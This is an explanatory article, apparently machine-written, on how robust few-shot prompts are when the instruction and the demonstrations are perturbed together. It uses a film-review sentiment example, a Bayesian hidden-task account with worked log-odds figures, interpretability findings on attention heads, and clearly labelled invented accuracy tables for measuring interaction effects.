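# How robust few-shot prompts are when the instruction and the examples change together

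## What is in a few-shot prompt, and what does it mean to perturb it?

A few-shot prompt is text that gives a language model an instruction, a few worked examples and a new input to answer. People use such prompts to classify documents, translate sentences or solve arithmetic problems, usually when they have a few labelled cases but not the thousands needed to retrain a model. The answers can depend on the prompt's wording and layout, including details that a human reader would overlook. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or accuracy vary across versions of a prompt that ask for the same thing.

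Researchers study a prompt's robustness by perturbing it, which means changing part of it in a controlled way and checking whether the output changes. Most tests change one part and hold the rest fixed. But the model's output depends on the whole prompt, and in practice the parts often change together. For example, a developer who rewrites an instruction may also swap some of the examples. A joint perturbation changes both the instruction and the examples, and its effect may differ from what separate tests of each would predict.

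### The parts of a prompt

This prompt sorts film reviews.

```
Classify the sentiment of each review as positive or negative.

Review: The plot was dull and far too long.
Sentiment: negative

Review: A warm, funny film with a great cast.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I walked out after twenty minutes.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The best film I have seen this year.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I expected to hate it and left smiling.
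Sentiment:
```

The top line is the instruction, which states the task in words. Below it are four demonstrations, each of which pairs an input (the review) with a label (the sentiment). The last review is the query, the new input that the model must label, and its correct label is "positive". The rest is the template, which consists of the field names "Review" and "Sentiment", the colons, the line breaks and the blank lines.

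Terms vary between papers. In *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) call the instruction a directive and the demonstrations exemplars. They also note that early work used "prompt" for the final input alone, while most authors now use it for the entire string.

In-context learning means doing a task from what the prompt contains, without changing the model's weights, the numerical values set in training. The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3. On the surface, the model only continues text, by computing how probable each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) is. The sample prompt stops where a label ought to come, and after four reviews that each end in "positive" or "negative", one of those two words is a likely continuation. Because the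 weights don't change, nothing carries over to the next prompt. Brown and colleagues called the setting few-shot when the prompt held several demonstrations (typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3), one-shot when it held one, and zero-shot when it held an instruction but no demonstrations. They left open whether the model learns a task on the spot or recognises one that it met in training. Schulhoff and colleagues find the word "learn" misleading for this reason, since a prompt may only specify a task that the model can already do.

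In symbols, the prompt is

$$P = T(I, D, x), \qquad D = ((x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)),$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $D$ the ordered list of $k$ demonstrations, $x$ the query and $T$ the template that joins them into one string. The sample prompt has $k = 4$. Its template writes out $I$, then "Review:" and "Sentiment:" around each pair in turn, then the query with its "Sentiment:" field left empty. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help* (2026) sets out a news-classification prompt as the same kind of concatenation, and with $k = 0$ the formula there shrinks to the instruction followed by the query.

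$D$ is a list rather than a set because a tester can change the order of the demonstrations. Some papers use notation that obscures this. For example, *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) puts the examples in set brackets, although the model always receives them in some order. $T$ is deterministic, as it is in *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues), a large dataset of model answers to many versions of the same questions. Fixing $I$, $D$, $x$ and $T$ therefore fixes the whole prompt, including its spacing, so any difference between two prompts comes from a change to at least one of these parts.

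A prompt can include an instruction more than once. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), a theoretical analysis of in-context learning, has separate notation for prompts that state the instruction at the top and prompts that attach an instruction, in the same or varying words, to every demonstration and to the query. *Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues, 2024) combines a task instruction at the top with a short "inline" question, such as "Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?", after each input. Repeating the instruction changes how much of it a single perturbation affects. A typo in the sample prompt's instruction spoils the only copy, but if the instruction were repeated beside each of the four demonstrations and the query, the same typo in one place would leave four clean copies.

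### What can change

The table lists the usual changes, each applied to the sample prompt.

| Part | Change | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Typo | "Clasify the sentiment of each reveiw as positive or negative." |
| Instruction | Synonym | "Classify" becomes "Categorize" |
| Instruction | Paraphrase | "For each review, state whether the sentiment is positive or negative." |
| Instruction | Deletion | The prompt begins at the first "Review:" |
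| Demonstrations | Choice | "The sound was awful and the jokes were worse." takes the place of "I walked out after twenty minutes." |
| Demonstrations | Number | The last two demonstrations go, and two remain |
| Demonstrations | Order | The first demonstration moves to fourth place |
| Demonstrations | Input wording | "The plot was dull and far too long." becomes "The story was boring and went on much too long." |
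| Demonstrations | Labels | "The plot was dull and far too long." carries the label "positive" |
| Template | Separators | "Review:" and "Sentiment:" become "Review -" and "Sentiment -" throughout |
| Template | Field names | "Review" and "Sentiment" become "Text" and "Label" throughout |

The changes in the table are not fully independent. Schulhoff and colleagues list six choices in designing a set of demonstrations: their number, their order, the balance of labels, the correctness of labels, the format, and how closely the inputs resemble the query. It is hard to change one without affecting another. For example, dropping only the last demonstration from the sample prompt would leave two negatives and one positive, changing both the number and the balance. The example in the table drops the last two to keep the labels balanced.

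"Perturbing the demonstrations" can mean different things. *A Task-Agnostic Framework for Multi-Prompt Generation* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptSuite, a tool that generates prompt variants part by part. It paraphrases only the instruction. For demonstrations, it can add surface noise, such as typos and stray spaces, or change which examples appear, how many there are and their order. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), Qiu, Peng and colleagues edit the inputs of the demonstrations and correct the label wherever an edit has reversed it, while keeping the order and the instruction fixed. Applying a result from one kind of perturbation to the other needs justification.

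The template has more parts than the table's two rows show. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a small grammar for it. A field consists of a descriptor ("Review"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for the text, and another string joins one field to the next. Sclar and colleagues vary the separators, the spacing and the capitalization of the descriptor, but never swap the descriptor for a synonym, because they want to guarantee that all the formats mean the same thing. By that standard, the last row of the table is the riskier of the two template changes, because "Label" tells a reader less than "Sentiment" does. They also adjust the instruction when a new format would make it false, for example when the answer options change from letters to numerals and the instruction names them. The sample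 prompt has a milder version of this problem, because the instruction still refers to reviews after "Review" becomes "Text".

A tester can also perturb the query. Mu and colleagues leave the instruction and demonstrations unchanged and alter only the query, using scrambled letters, look-alike characters, reordered words, homophones and irrelevant added sentences. For example, "I expected to hate it" might become "I expcteed to hate it". This tests how a model handles messy input.

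### When a changed answer is a fault

Whether a changed answer counts against the model depends on what the perturbation did to the meaning of the prompt.

An intent-preserving perturbation is one after which the prompt still asks for the same task and the same correct answer. The idea goes back to *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024), which calls two prompts "intent-aligned" if they are designed to elicit responses based on the same goal, intent or meaning, even if they differ in wording, template or minor spelling. *DOVE* adopts this definition. Its weakness is that it depends on what the designer was trying to do, and a designer can be wrong about what a rewording does. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use a test that someone other than the designer can apply, which is that the change must leave the expected answer the same and must not remove information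 the question needs. They had a language model judge samples of their altered prompts, and three expert annotators label the kinds of change most likely to do damage, such as typos and merged words.

Two annotators checked 100 machine-written paraphrases from PromptSuite and judged that 96% kept the meaning of the instruction. One of the failures had replaced "sentiment" with "emotional tone". The two can differ in a review such as "I cried for an hour and want to see it again", where the tone is sad but the sentiment is positive.

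A corrupting perturbation removes or falsifies something the prompt was supposed to convey. Shivagunde and colleagues corrupt prompts deliberately to find out which parts matter. They replace instructions with random words of the same total length, give demonstrations wrong labels from the right set, replace inputs with random sentences from the web, or remove whole parts. Removing the instruction is a borderline case, because a directive can be implicit. Schulhoff and colleagues give the example of a prompt that shows one English word with its Spanish translation and then a second English word on its own. Most people would also recognise the sample prompt as a sentiment task without its top line. But the reader would then have to infer from the demonstrations that only two answers are allowed, so deletion still counts as a corruption.

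Other perturbations come out of a deliberate search for failure. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, state the search as an optimisation problem. In the notation used above, and with the demonstrations held fixed, it reads

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{(x, y)} \mathcal{L}\big(f(T(I + \delta, D, x)),\, y\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\delta$ is an edit to the instruction, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of edits that the tester allows, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, a number that is larger when the model's response is worse given the correct answer $y$. An algorithm tries many edits, looking for the one that raises the loss most over a whole dataset of queries. "Adversarially searched" describes only how the tester found the edit. Whether the edit preserves the prompt's meaning depends on $\mathcal{C}$. If the set contains only harmless typos and true synonyms, the search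 returns the worst of the intent-preserving edits, but if it also includes wrong labels or misleading synonyms, the search may well return a corruption. Zhu and colleagues showed their prompts to human judges, and at least 85% of them found the prompts acceptable, which is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that every prompt is.

Now suppose that the model answers "positive" to the clean sample prompt and "negative" after a faithful paraphrase of the instruction. The correct answer is the same in both cases, so one of the two answers must be wrong, and one can conclude this without knowing which. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which adapted the idea from software testing, calls such a check an invariance test and points out that it works even on unlabelled data. It makes no difference whether the tester drew the paraphrase at random or hunted for it, so long as the intent survived. (The reverse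 inference fails: a model that gives the same answer twice may be wrong twice.)

This argument does not hold for corruptions. If we swap all four labels in the sample prompt, a model that now answers "negative" may be following the demonstrations, while a model that still answers "positive" may be following the instruction. Because the two parts of the prompt conflict, neither answer is clearly wrong. Such experiments can show which part of the prompt a model relies on, but a changed answer is not in itself an error.

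A model can be wrong to keep its answer when the prompt changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes this point about classifiers in general, which can react to irrelevant changes and can also fail to react to changes that alter the correct answer. If a new instruction asked whether each review mentions the cast, yes or no, and the demonstrations were relabeled to match, a model that still answered "positive" would be wrong. Invariance tests would miss this error, since a model that ignored its prompt altogether would pass all of them.

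Two changes that each preserve a prompt's intent may not preserve it when combined. If the sample instruction is shortened to "Classify each review.", the demonstrations still show which two answers are wanted. If all the demonstrations are removed instead, the full instruction still names the two answers. But with both changes, nothing in the prompt rules out "mixed" or "four stars". A joint perturbation therefore has to be checked for intent with both changes in place.

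### Four versions of one prompt

The simplest test of a joint perturbation needs four prompts. Let $I'$ be an intent-preserving variant of the instruction and $D'$ an intent-preserving variant of the demonstrations. The query and the template are the same in all four.

**Clean, $T(I, D, x)$.** The sample prompt exactly as it stands above.

**Instruction perturbed, $T(I', D, x)$.** A paraphrase replaces the top line.

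```
For each review, state whether the sentiment is positive or negative.

Review: The plot was dull and far too long.
Sentiment: negative

Review: A warm, funny film with a great cast.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I walked out after twenty minutes.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The best film I have seen this year.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I expected to hate it and left smiling.
Sentiment:
```

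**Demonstrations perturbed, $T(I, D', x)$.** The original instruction returns. The four inputs have new wording, with their number, order and labels unchanged.

```
Classify the sentiment of each review as positive or negative.

Review: The story was boring and went on much too long.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Funny and kind-hearted, with superb actors.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Twenty minutes in, I got up and left.
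Sentiment: negative

Review: My favourite film of the year so far.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I expected to hate it and left smiling.
Sentiment:
```

**Both perturbed, $T(I', D', x)$.** The paraphrased instruction stands above the reworded demonstrations.

```
For each review, state whether the sentiment is positive or negative.

Review: The story was boring and went on much too long.
Sentiment: negative

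Review: Funny and kind-hearted, with superb actors.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Twenty minutes in, I got up and left.
Sentiment: negative

Review: My favourite film of the year so far.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I expected to hate it and left smiling.
Sentiment:
```

The correct answer is "positive" in all four. Running only the first three shows the effect of each change alone. The fourth is needed to measure the interaction, which is the difference between the changes' combined effect and the sum of their separate effects.

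## Why do the instruction and the examples determine the output together?

A language model computes one probability distribution for the next token, $p(y \mid T(I, D, x))$, and every part of the prompt can affect it. The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it, and the layer adds the result to the vector there. The sample prompt ends with "Sentiment:", and the model makes its prediction from the vector at that last position. A head there can draw on the word "Classify", the four labels and the query at once, but its weights sum to one, so more weight on one of them leaves less for the others.

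The parts of the prompt also mix before that point. Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the vectors for the demonstrations contain information from the instruction above them, but not the reverse. If we paraphrase the instruction, the vectors for all four demonstrations change too, although their text does not. Nothing in this design ensures that the effects of changing the instruction and changing the demonstrations will be additive.

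### The hidden-task account

One theory predicts how the effects should combine. It treats in-context learning as inference about a hidden task, an idea that Xie and colleagues set out in 2021. A model's training text contains many tasks, and a prompt serves as evidence about which of them it belongs to. Write $h$ for a candidate task. Leaving aside what the query itself reveals about the task, the model's prediction is an average over the candidates, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

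$$p(y \mid I, D, x) = \sum_h p(y \mid x, h)\, p(h \mid I, D).$$

If the instruction and the demonstrations are independent given the task, Bayes' rule gives the weights:

$$p(h \mid I, D) \propto p(h)\, p(I \mid h)\, p(D \mid h).$$

Here $p(h)$ is the prior, the probability of the task before any prompt. The other two terms are the probabilities of seeing this instruction and these demonstrations if $h$ were the task. Most earlier versions of the theory left the instruction out or treated it as a fixed part of the format. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the instruction its own term and splits $p(D \mid h)$ into a product with one factor for each demonstration.

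The formula describes the predictions a well-trained model should make, but the network need not carry out the calculation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, calls this "amortized" inference. Training builds the inference rule into the weights once, and the model then reuses it without explicitly applying Bayes' rule to a written-down prior.

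### A worked example

The account is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. With one intended task $h^*$ and one rival $h'$, the products turn into sums:

$$\log\frac{p(h^* \mid I, D)}{p(h' \mid I, D)} = \log\frac{p(h^*)}{p(h')} + \log\frac{p(I \mid h^*)}{p(I \mid h')} + \sum_{n=1}^{k} \log\frac{p(x_n, y_n \mid h^*)}{p(x_n, y_n \mid h')}.$$

The logistic function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, converts a total of $s$ back into a probability. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form to model how a language model's behaviour shifts as the number of demonstrations grows.

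Suppose the two tasks start out equally probable, so the prior contributes 0. The instruction adds 1, and each of the four demonstrations adds 0.5. We can then compare the clean prompt with three damaged ones.

| Prompt | Log-odds | Probability of the intended task | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 + 2 = 3 | 95.3% | |
| Instruction's evidence lost | 0 + 2 = 2 | 88.1% | 7.2 |
| Half of the demonstrations' evidence lost | 1 + 1 = 2 | 88.1% | 7.2 |
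| Both lost | 0 + 1 = 1 | 73.1% | 22.2 |

The separate losses sum to 14.4 points, but the joint loss is 22.2. The extra 7.8 points come from the shape of the logistic curve, which is nearly flat close to 100% and steepest at 50%. The first loss of evidence causes a drop of 7.2 points and moves the prompt to a steeper part of the curve, where losing the same amount of evidence again causes a drop of 15.0 points. This happens even though the instruction and the demonstrations don't influence each other here, since their evidence adds up exactly in log-odds.

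For a weaker prompt the pattern reverses. If the clean total were 0, the model would start at 50%, and each loss alone would lower that by 23.1 points. Both together would lower it by 38.1 points, which is less than the sum of 46.2. So the account predicts that joint perturbations do disproportionate damage to prompts that work well, but not to prompts that barely work.

The numbers are illustrative, and two of the simplifications matter. The first is that every demonstration adds the same amount of evidence. Bigelow and colleagues model the total evidence as growing more slowly than the number of demonstrations. If so, dropping half the demonstrations would remove less than half of the evidence. A correct demonstration can even favour the rival task, which reduces the evidence for the intended one. The second simplification is treating the probability of the intended task as accuracy, although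 a rival task may happen to give the right answer.

In an example from Tong and colleagues, the demonstrations are "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris", and the query is "USA". Both pairs fit "name the capital" and "name the largest city" equally well, so they add nothing to the log-odds between those two tasks. But the answer to the query is Washington under the first task and New York under the second. If the prompt also had an instruction to name the capital, that instruction would supply all the evidence for choosing between them, and a typo that obscured the word "capital" could change the answer. If the demonstrations were "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" instead, they alone would rule out capitals. The damage a vague instruction does therefore depends on which demonstrations follow it.

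Tong and colleagues tested whether such differences matter in practice by asking two Qwen3 models to name a sport for each of a fixed set of countries. The demonstrations came either from a pool of distinctive national sports or from a pool that several rules could explain. With eight demonstrations, the smaller model's accuracy was 56% with the distinctive pool and 16% with the other, while the larger model's was 60% and 20%.

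The account also says something about the number of demonstrations. For a task that the model met in training, with an instruction that it has seen paired with that task, Tong and colleagues derive a bound that holds once $k$ is large enough:

$$\big|\,M(y \mid P) - p(y \mid x, h^*)\,\big| \le \beta e^{-\alpha k} + \varepsilon.$$

The left side is the gap between the probability that the actual model $M$ gives an answer and that answer's probability if the task were known for certain. The rate $\alpha$ depends on how well each demonstration separates the intended task from its closest alternative, and $\varepsilon$ covers the model's departures from ideal inference. A shared instruction affects only $\beta$ because it counts as evidence once, however many demonstrations follow. Repeating it beside every demonstration doesn't change this, since the copies are not independent evidence.

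When the instruction varies from one demonstration to the next, adding demonstrations can also add misleading evidence. Tong and colleagues illustrated this with a three-digit addition problem and between 1 and 50 worked sums, with the operator symbol standing in for the instruction. When every demonstration used "×" in place of "+" but still gave the sum as its answer, the probability of the correct digits was unstable at first and settled as demonstrations were added. When each demonstration used a randomly chosen "×", "/" or "−", the probability continued to make large jumps even with many demonstrations. The experiment used one model and one query, so it is better evidence that the pattern can occur than that it is common.

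### Where the independence assumption fails

The worked example assumes that, once the task is known, the instruction has no bearing on how to interpret the demonstrations. Without that assumption, the last term has to include the instruction:

$$p(h \mid I, D) \propto p(h)\, p(I \mid h)\, p(D \mid h, I).$$

Adding "Some of the labels below are wrong" to the sample instruction would make each demonstration weaker evidence for the intended task. If each demonstration's contribution fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the total would be 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and deleting the whole instruction would raise it to 4 × 0.5 = 2. An instruction can also make demonstrations more informative. If the labels were "A" and "B", a line defining "A" as positive would give each demonstration a meaning it otherwise lacks. And if the instruction contradicts the demonstrations, the model has to resolve a conflict that exists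 only when both are present.

The formula also fails, though less obviously, when the two parts repeat each other. In the sample prompt, both the instruction and the demonstrations indicate that the answer should be "positive" or "negative". If $h$ stands only for "judge the sentiment", knowing $h$ does not settle the label words, and the two parts are not independent evidence about them, because whoever wrote the instruction probably picked the labels to match. Including the label words in $h$ can repair the formula, but then the demonstrations are evidence about several things at once, and it matters which of them the model uses.

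### What demonstrations convey besides the mapping

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) casts doubt on the idea that demonstrations teach a model the mapping from inputs to labels. Replacing the demonstrations' labels with random ones from the task's label set lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The experiments used 16 demonstrations per prompt, up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. Even when every label was wrong, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks, although it did noticeably worse on classification.

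Min and colleagues then removed other properties of the demonstrations. They ran each model with both a direct method, which picks the most probable label given the input, and a channel method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable.

| What the demonstrations lost | How | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mapping | Random labels from the correct set | Drop of 0 to 5 points |
| Typical inputs | Random sentences from an outside corpus as inputs | Drop of 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested |
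| Label set | Random English words as labels | Drop of 5 to 16 points (direct) or 0 to 2 (channel) |
| Pairing of inputs with labels | Inputs alone, or labels alone | Close to having no demonstrations, or worse |

This fits the hidden-task account. Film reviews with the wrong labels still show that the inputs are film reviews, that the answers are "positive" and "negative", and that each answer comes after its review. That is enough to separate sentiment classification from most other tasks, and a model that already associates praise with the word "positive" can supply the mapping itself. Min and colleagues drew a similar conclusion. They also suggested that instructions and demonstrations have largely the same role, bringing out an ability the model already has, but they didn't test this because their experiments changed only the demonstrations.

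The result is an average with some large exceptions. On one dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also pointed to later work by Kim and colleagues, who found that reversing the labels substantially lowers classification performance. Reversal is a harsher test than randomization because in a two-label task about half of the random labels are still correct.

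Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, offered an explanation of why wrong labels do so little harm. They tested four instruction-tuned models (models with further training to follow instructions) on nine classification datasets, and compared each response with and without five demonstrations. They divided the improvement into three components:

- **Label space.** The model had given an answer outside the allowed set, such as "neutral" in a two-way sentiment task, and now gives a correct one.
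- **Format.** The model had given an allowed answer in a form that the scoring script doesn't recognise, such as "no-entailment" for "non-entailment", and now gives a correct answer in a form that it does.
- **Discrimination.** The model had given a valid but wrong answer and now gives the right one.

For each component, Long and colleagues subtracted the losses from the gains. Label space and format improved for every model and dataset. Discrimination was erratic, and on every dataset it got worse for at least one model. When they made all the labels in the demonstrations wrong, discrimination fell sharply, but the gains in label space and format hardly changed. Since those gains made up most of the benefit, overall accuracy fell much less than one might expect. So the mapping from inputs to labels matters, but for randomly chosen demonstrations it accounts for a small share of the total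 benefit.

In their next experiment, they started from a basic prompt and added demonstrations, a detailed instruction listing the allowed labels, or both. Each addition alone improved accuracy by a similar amount, except with Llama 2, and the demonstrations added little once the detailed instruction was present. For the three models other than Llama 2, removing either addition from the full prompt therefore lowers accuracy only slightly, while removing both lowers it a lot, as in the log-odds example.

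The cause may be saturation. For two of the models, the detailed instruction alone got every response into a form the script could score, so the demonstrations had no formatting errors left to fix. Long and colleagues added and removed whole components, and rewording them might have a different effect.

### Do instructions and demonstrations use the same machinery?

A model can process two parts of a prompt differently even when they supply the same information. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) investigates this with function vectors. A function vector is a sum of average attention-head outputs that makes a model perform a particular task when added to its internal state. Todd and colleagues (2024) introduced the method for demonstrations.

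1. Collect prompts for one task, such as naming capitals, that the model answers correctly. Record what each attention head outputs at the last token, and average over the prompts.
2. Make uninformative versions of the prompts by shuffling the labels among the demonstrations.
3. Run an uninformative prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The increase in the probability of the correct answer is that head's causal score.
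4. Pick the heads with the highest scores across many tasks (20 in this study). For each task, add up their averages from step 1 to get the function vector.

Davidson and colleagues extended this to prompts that contain an instruction and a query but no demonstrations. They had a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, write a few hundred candidate instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so for step 2 they replaced it with random tokens, Wikipedia text, or instructions for other tasks, all of similar length and probability to the original. They used about 50 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating single words. They concentrated on four Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, two of them base models and two with post-training (the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions).

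Adding the instruction vectors about a third of the way through the network raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The vectors therefore capture part of what a prompt does, but accuracy is still well below what a real prompt achieves. For example, the post-trained 8-billion-parameter model got about 8% of bare queries right, and about 85% with either good instructions or ten demonstrations.

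The top attention heads for instructions and for demonstrations were mostly different. The two top-20 lists shared 7 heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter models. The demonstration heads also had higher causal scores, averaging 2.2 to 4.8 times those of the instruction heads. Davidson and colleagues infer that the model handles instructions more diffusely, through many heads that each contribute a little.

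Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors from the heads found with one kind of prompt, instructions or demonstrations, and the average outputs recorded with the other. All the mixed vectors did worse than the matched ones, but accuracy usually fell less when instruction heads were combined with demonstration outputs than in the opposite mix. They conclude that instructions rely on heads that play a minor part in handling demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions. They support this with the causal scores, which are higher for instruction heads in the demonstration setting than for demonstration heads in the instruction setting. But as a share of the scores of the heads found in each setting, the instruction heads reach 16% to 25% and the demonstration heads 28% to 50%, which suggests the opposite. The difference in accuracy is therefore better evidence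 for the asymmetry.

Adding the instruction vector and the demonstration vector together gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in three of the four models. The two vectors may carry complementary information, but part of the gain comes from a stronger push in the same direction, since adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models and tests. Davidson and colleagues leave open how large that part is.

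*Causal Head Gating* (2025) suggests a similar degree of separation using a different method, switching heads off. On a pluralization task, switching off heads to disable instruction-following cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with demonstrations fell only to 92%. Disabling learning from demonstrations cut accuracy with demonstrations to 0%, but it also cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%, apparently because the model relied on some of the same heads to follow instructions.

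In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much more overlap. They translated each head's output into the vocabulary words closest to it, and selected the heads whose words describe the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models that Davidson and colleagues used, instructions and demonstrations shared 73% of these heads on average. The heads were more active in prompts that succeeded than in prompts that failed, and they usually became more active with more demonstrations. But in a task of naming a product's maker, the ambiguous demonstration "Hwasong-6: North Korea" weakened the heads for that task and strengthened those for naming the product's country. This is roughly what we would expect from the hidden-task account if we treat head activity as a measure of evidence.

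The two findings are compatible because the studies selected heads by different criteria. Davidson and colleagues chose heads for their effect on the answer, whereas Yang and colleagues chose them for the words that their outputs resemble. Yang and colleagues' standard was also lenient, requiring only one match among the top ten words in at least a tenth of the prompts. These shared heads accounted for anywhere from 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Opiełka and Rosenbusch (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal (almost unrelated in direction) when they come from different question formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice. Ten question-answer pairs and a one-line instruction also differ in format, so some of the separation that Davidson and colleagues found may reflect the layout of the prompts rather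 than the way they convey the task.

The most plausible reading is that instructions and demonstrations reach a partly shared representation of the task by partly separate routes. This could explain why a prompt with both often survives damage to one of them. The evidence doesn't show what happens when both are damaged, because Davidson and colleagues took their recordings only from prompts with either an instruction or demonstrations, not both. It is still unknown whether a reworded instruction changes the output of the demonstration heads. Davidson and colleagues also left out several classification tasks, including sentiment, because short instructions often failed to specify the answer format. Long and colleagues found that format matters most for those tasks.

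### How much the template and the question contribute

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approached the problem from the output side. They first asked why two prompts with the same meaning give different probabilities for the same token. If $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$ are the model's internal vectors for the two prompts at some layer, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability of token $y$, then to a first approximation

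$$|\Delta \log \pi(y)| \le \lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0 \rVert.$$

The first factor, the gradient, measures how steeply the output responds to changes in the vector, and the second is the distance between the prompts. Liu and Chu found that the distance between equivalent prompts grows as the network processes them, from near 0 in the early layers of Llama-3.2-3B to about 70 in the last ones. This growth outweighs the fall in the gradient, so the bound stays loose. A loose bound allows a large difference in the output but doesn't produce one, so they also overwrote one prompt's vector with the other's partway through the network. In Qwen1.5-4B, doing this three-quarters of the way up cut the average difference in log probability from 2.49 to 0.73. Some reduction was inevitable, since overwriting the vector leaves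 the two computations fewer layers in which to diverge.

They then measured how much of the variation in the output comes from the template and how much from the question. They combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, and ran every combination on 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. The outcome was a logit, the raw score that a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. For template $t$ and question $q$, a regression of this kind has the form

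$$z_{tq} = \mu + a_t + b_q + e_{tq},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_t$ and $b_q$ are the contributions of the template and the question, and $e_{tq}$ is whatever remains. An analysis of variance then gives each term's share of the total variation. The template's share was well above the question's in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

This result doesn't show that the template matters more than the question for the answer, because a template that raises the logits of all four options equally leaves the model's choice unchanged. The templates also differ in more than wording. Only some end in "Answer:", and after the others the natural next token may not be an option letter, which would lower the logit for reasons unrelated to how well the model understood the task. Each pairing of template and question has only one logit, so any interaction between the two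 is mixed into the remainder. None of the templates contained demonstrations, so the result doesn't show how the variation in a few-shot prompt would divide between the instruction and the examples.

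## How do you tell a joint effect from two separate ones?

Run the four versions of the sample prompt on a large set of queries, and let $A$ be the accuracy of each version, with a subscript for the part that the tester perturbed. If each change did the same damage whether or not the other was present, the first three accuracies would predict the fourth:

$$A_{\text{predicted}} = A_{\text{instruction}} + A_{\text{demonstrations}} - A_{\text{clean}}.$$

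The interaction is the gap between the real accuracy and this additive prediction:

$$\text{interaction} = A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{instruction}} - A_{\text{demonstrations}} + A_{\text{clean}}.$$

Here is an invented table, with accuracies in percent.

| Invented table 1 | Clean demonstrations | Perturbed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Clean instruction | 90 | 80 |
| Perturbed instruction | 84 | 62 |

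The new instruction alone lowers the score by 6 points and the new demonstrations alone lower it by 10, so the additive prediction is 74%. The actual score is 62%, which makes the interaction −12, meaning that the two changes together lower the score by 12 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The columns show the same gap, since the new instruction lowers the score by 6 points with clean demonstrations and by 18 with perturbed ones.

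A second invented table has the same clean accuracy but a different pattern.

| Invented table 2 | Clean demonstrations | Perturbed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Clean instruction | 90 | 80 |
| Perturbed instruction | 70 | 78 |

The additive prediction is now 60% and the actual accuracy is 78%, so the interaction is +18 points. The faults partly offset each other. This could happen if the new instruction no longer named the allowed labels but the new demonstrations happened to make them more obvious. Despite the positive interaction, the doubly perturbed prompt is still 12 points less accurate than the clean one.

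### Accuracy or log-odds?

The formula counts a point of accuracy the same everywhere on the scale. In the hidden-task example, the evidence added up exactly in log-odds, but the joint loss was still larger than the sum of the separate losses. Some of the −12 in the first table could have the same cause.

To check, convert the accuracies to odds. An accuracy of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, 84% is 5.25 to 1, and 80% is 4 to 1. Adding effects in log-odds means multiplying odds, so the prediction for both changes is

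$$9 \times \frac{5.25}{9} \times \frac{4}{9} \approx 2.33,$$

or an accuracy of 70%. About 4 of the 12 points therefore come from measuring in accuracy, and 8 remain.

| | Prediction, additive in accuracy | Prediction, additive in log-odds | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | 74% | 70% | 62% |
| Table 2 | 60% | 51% | 78% |

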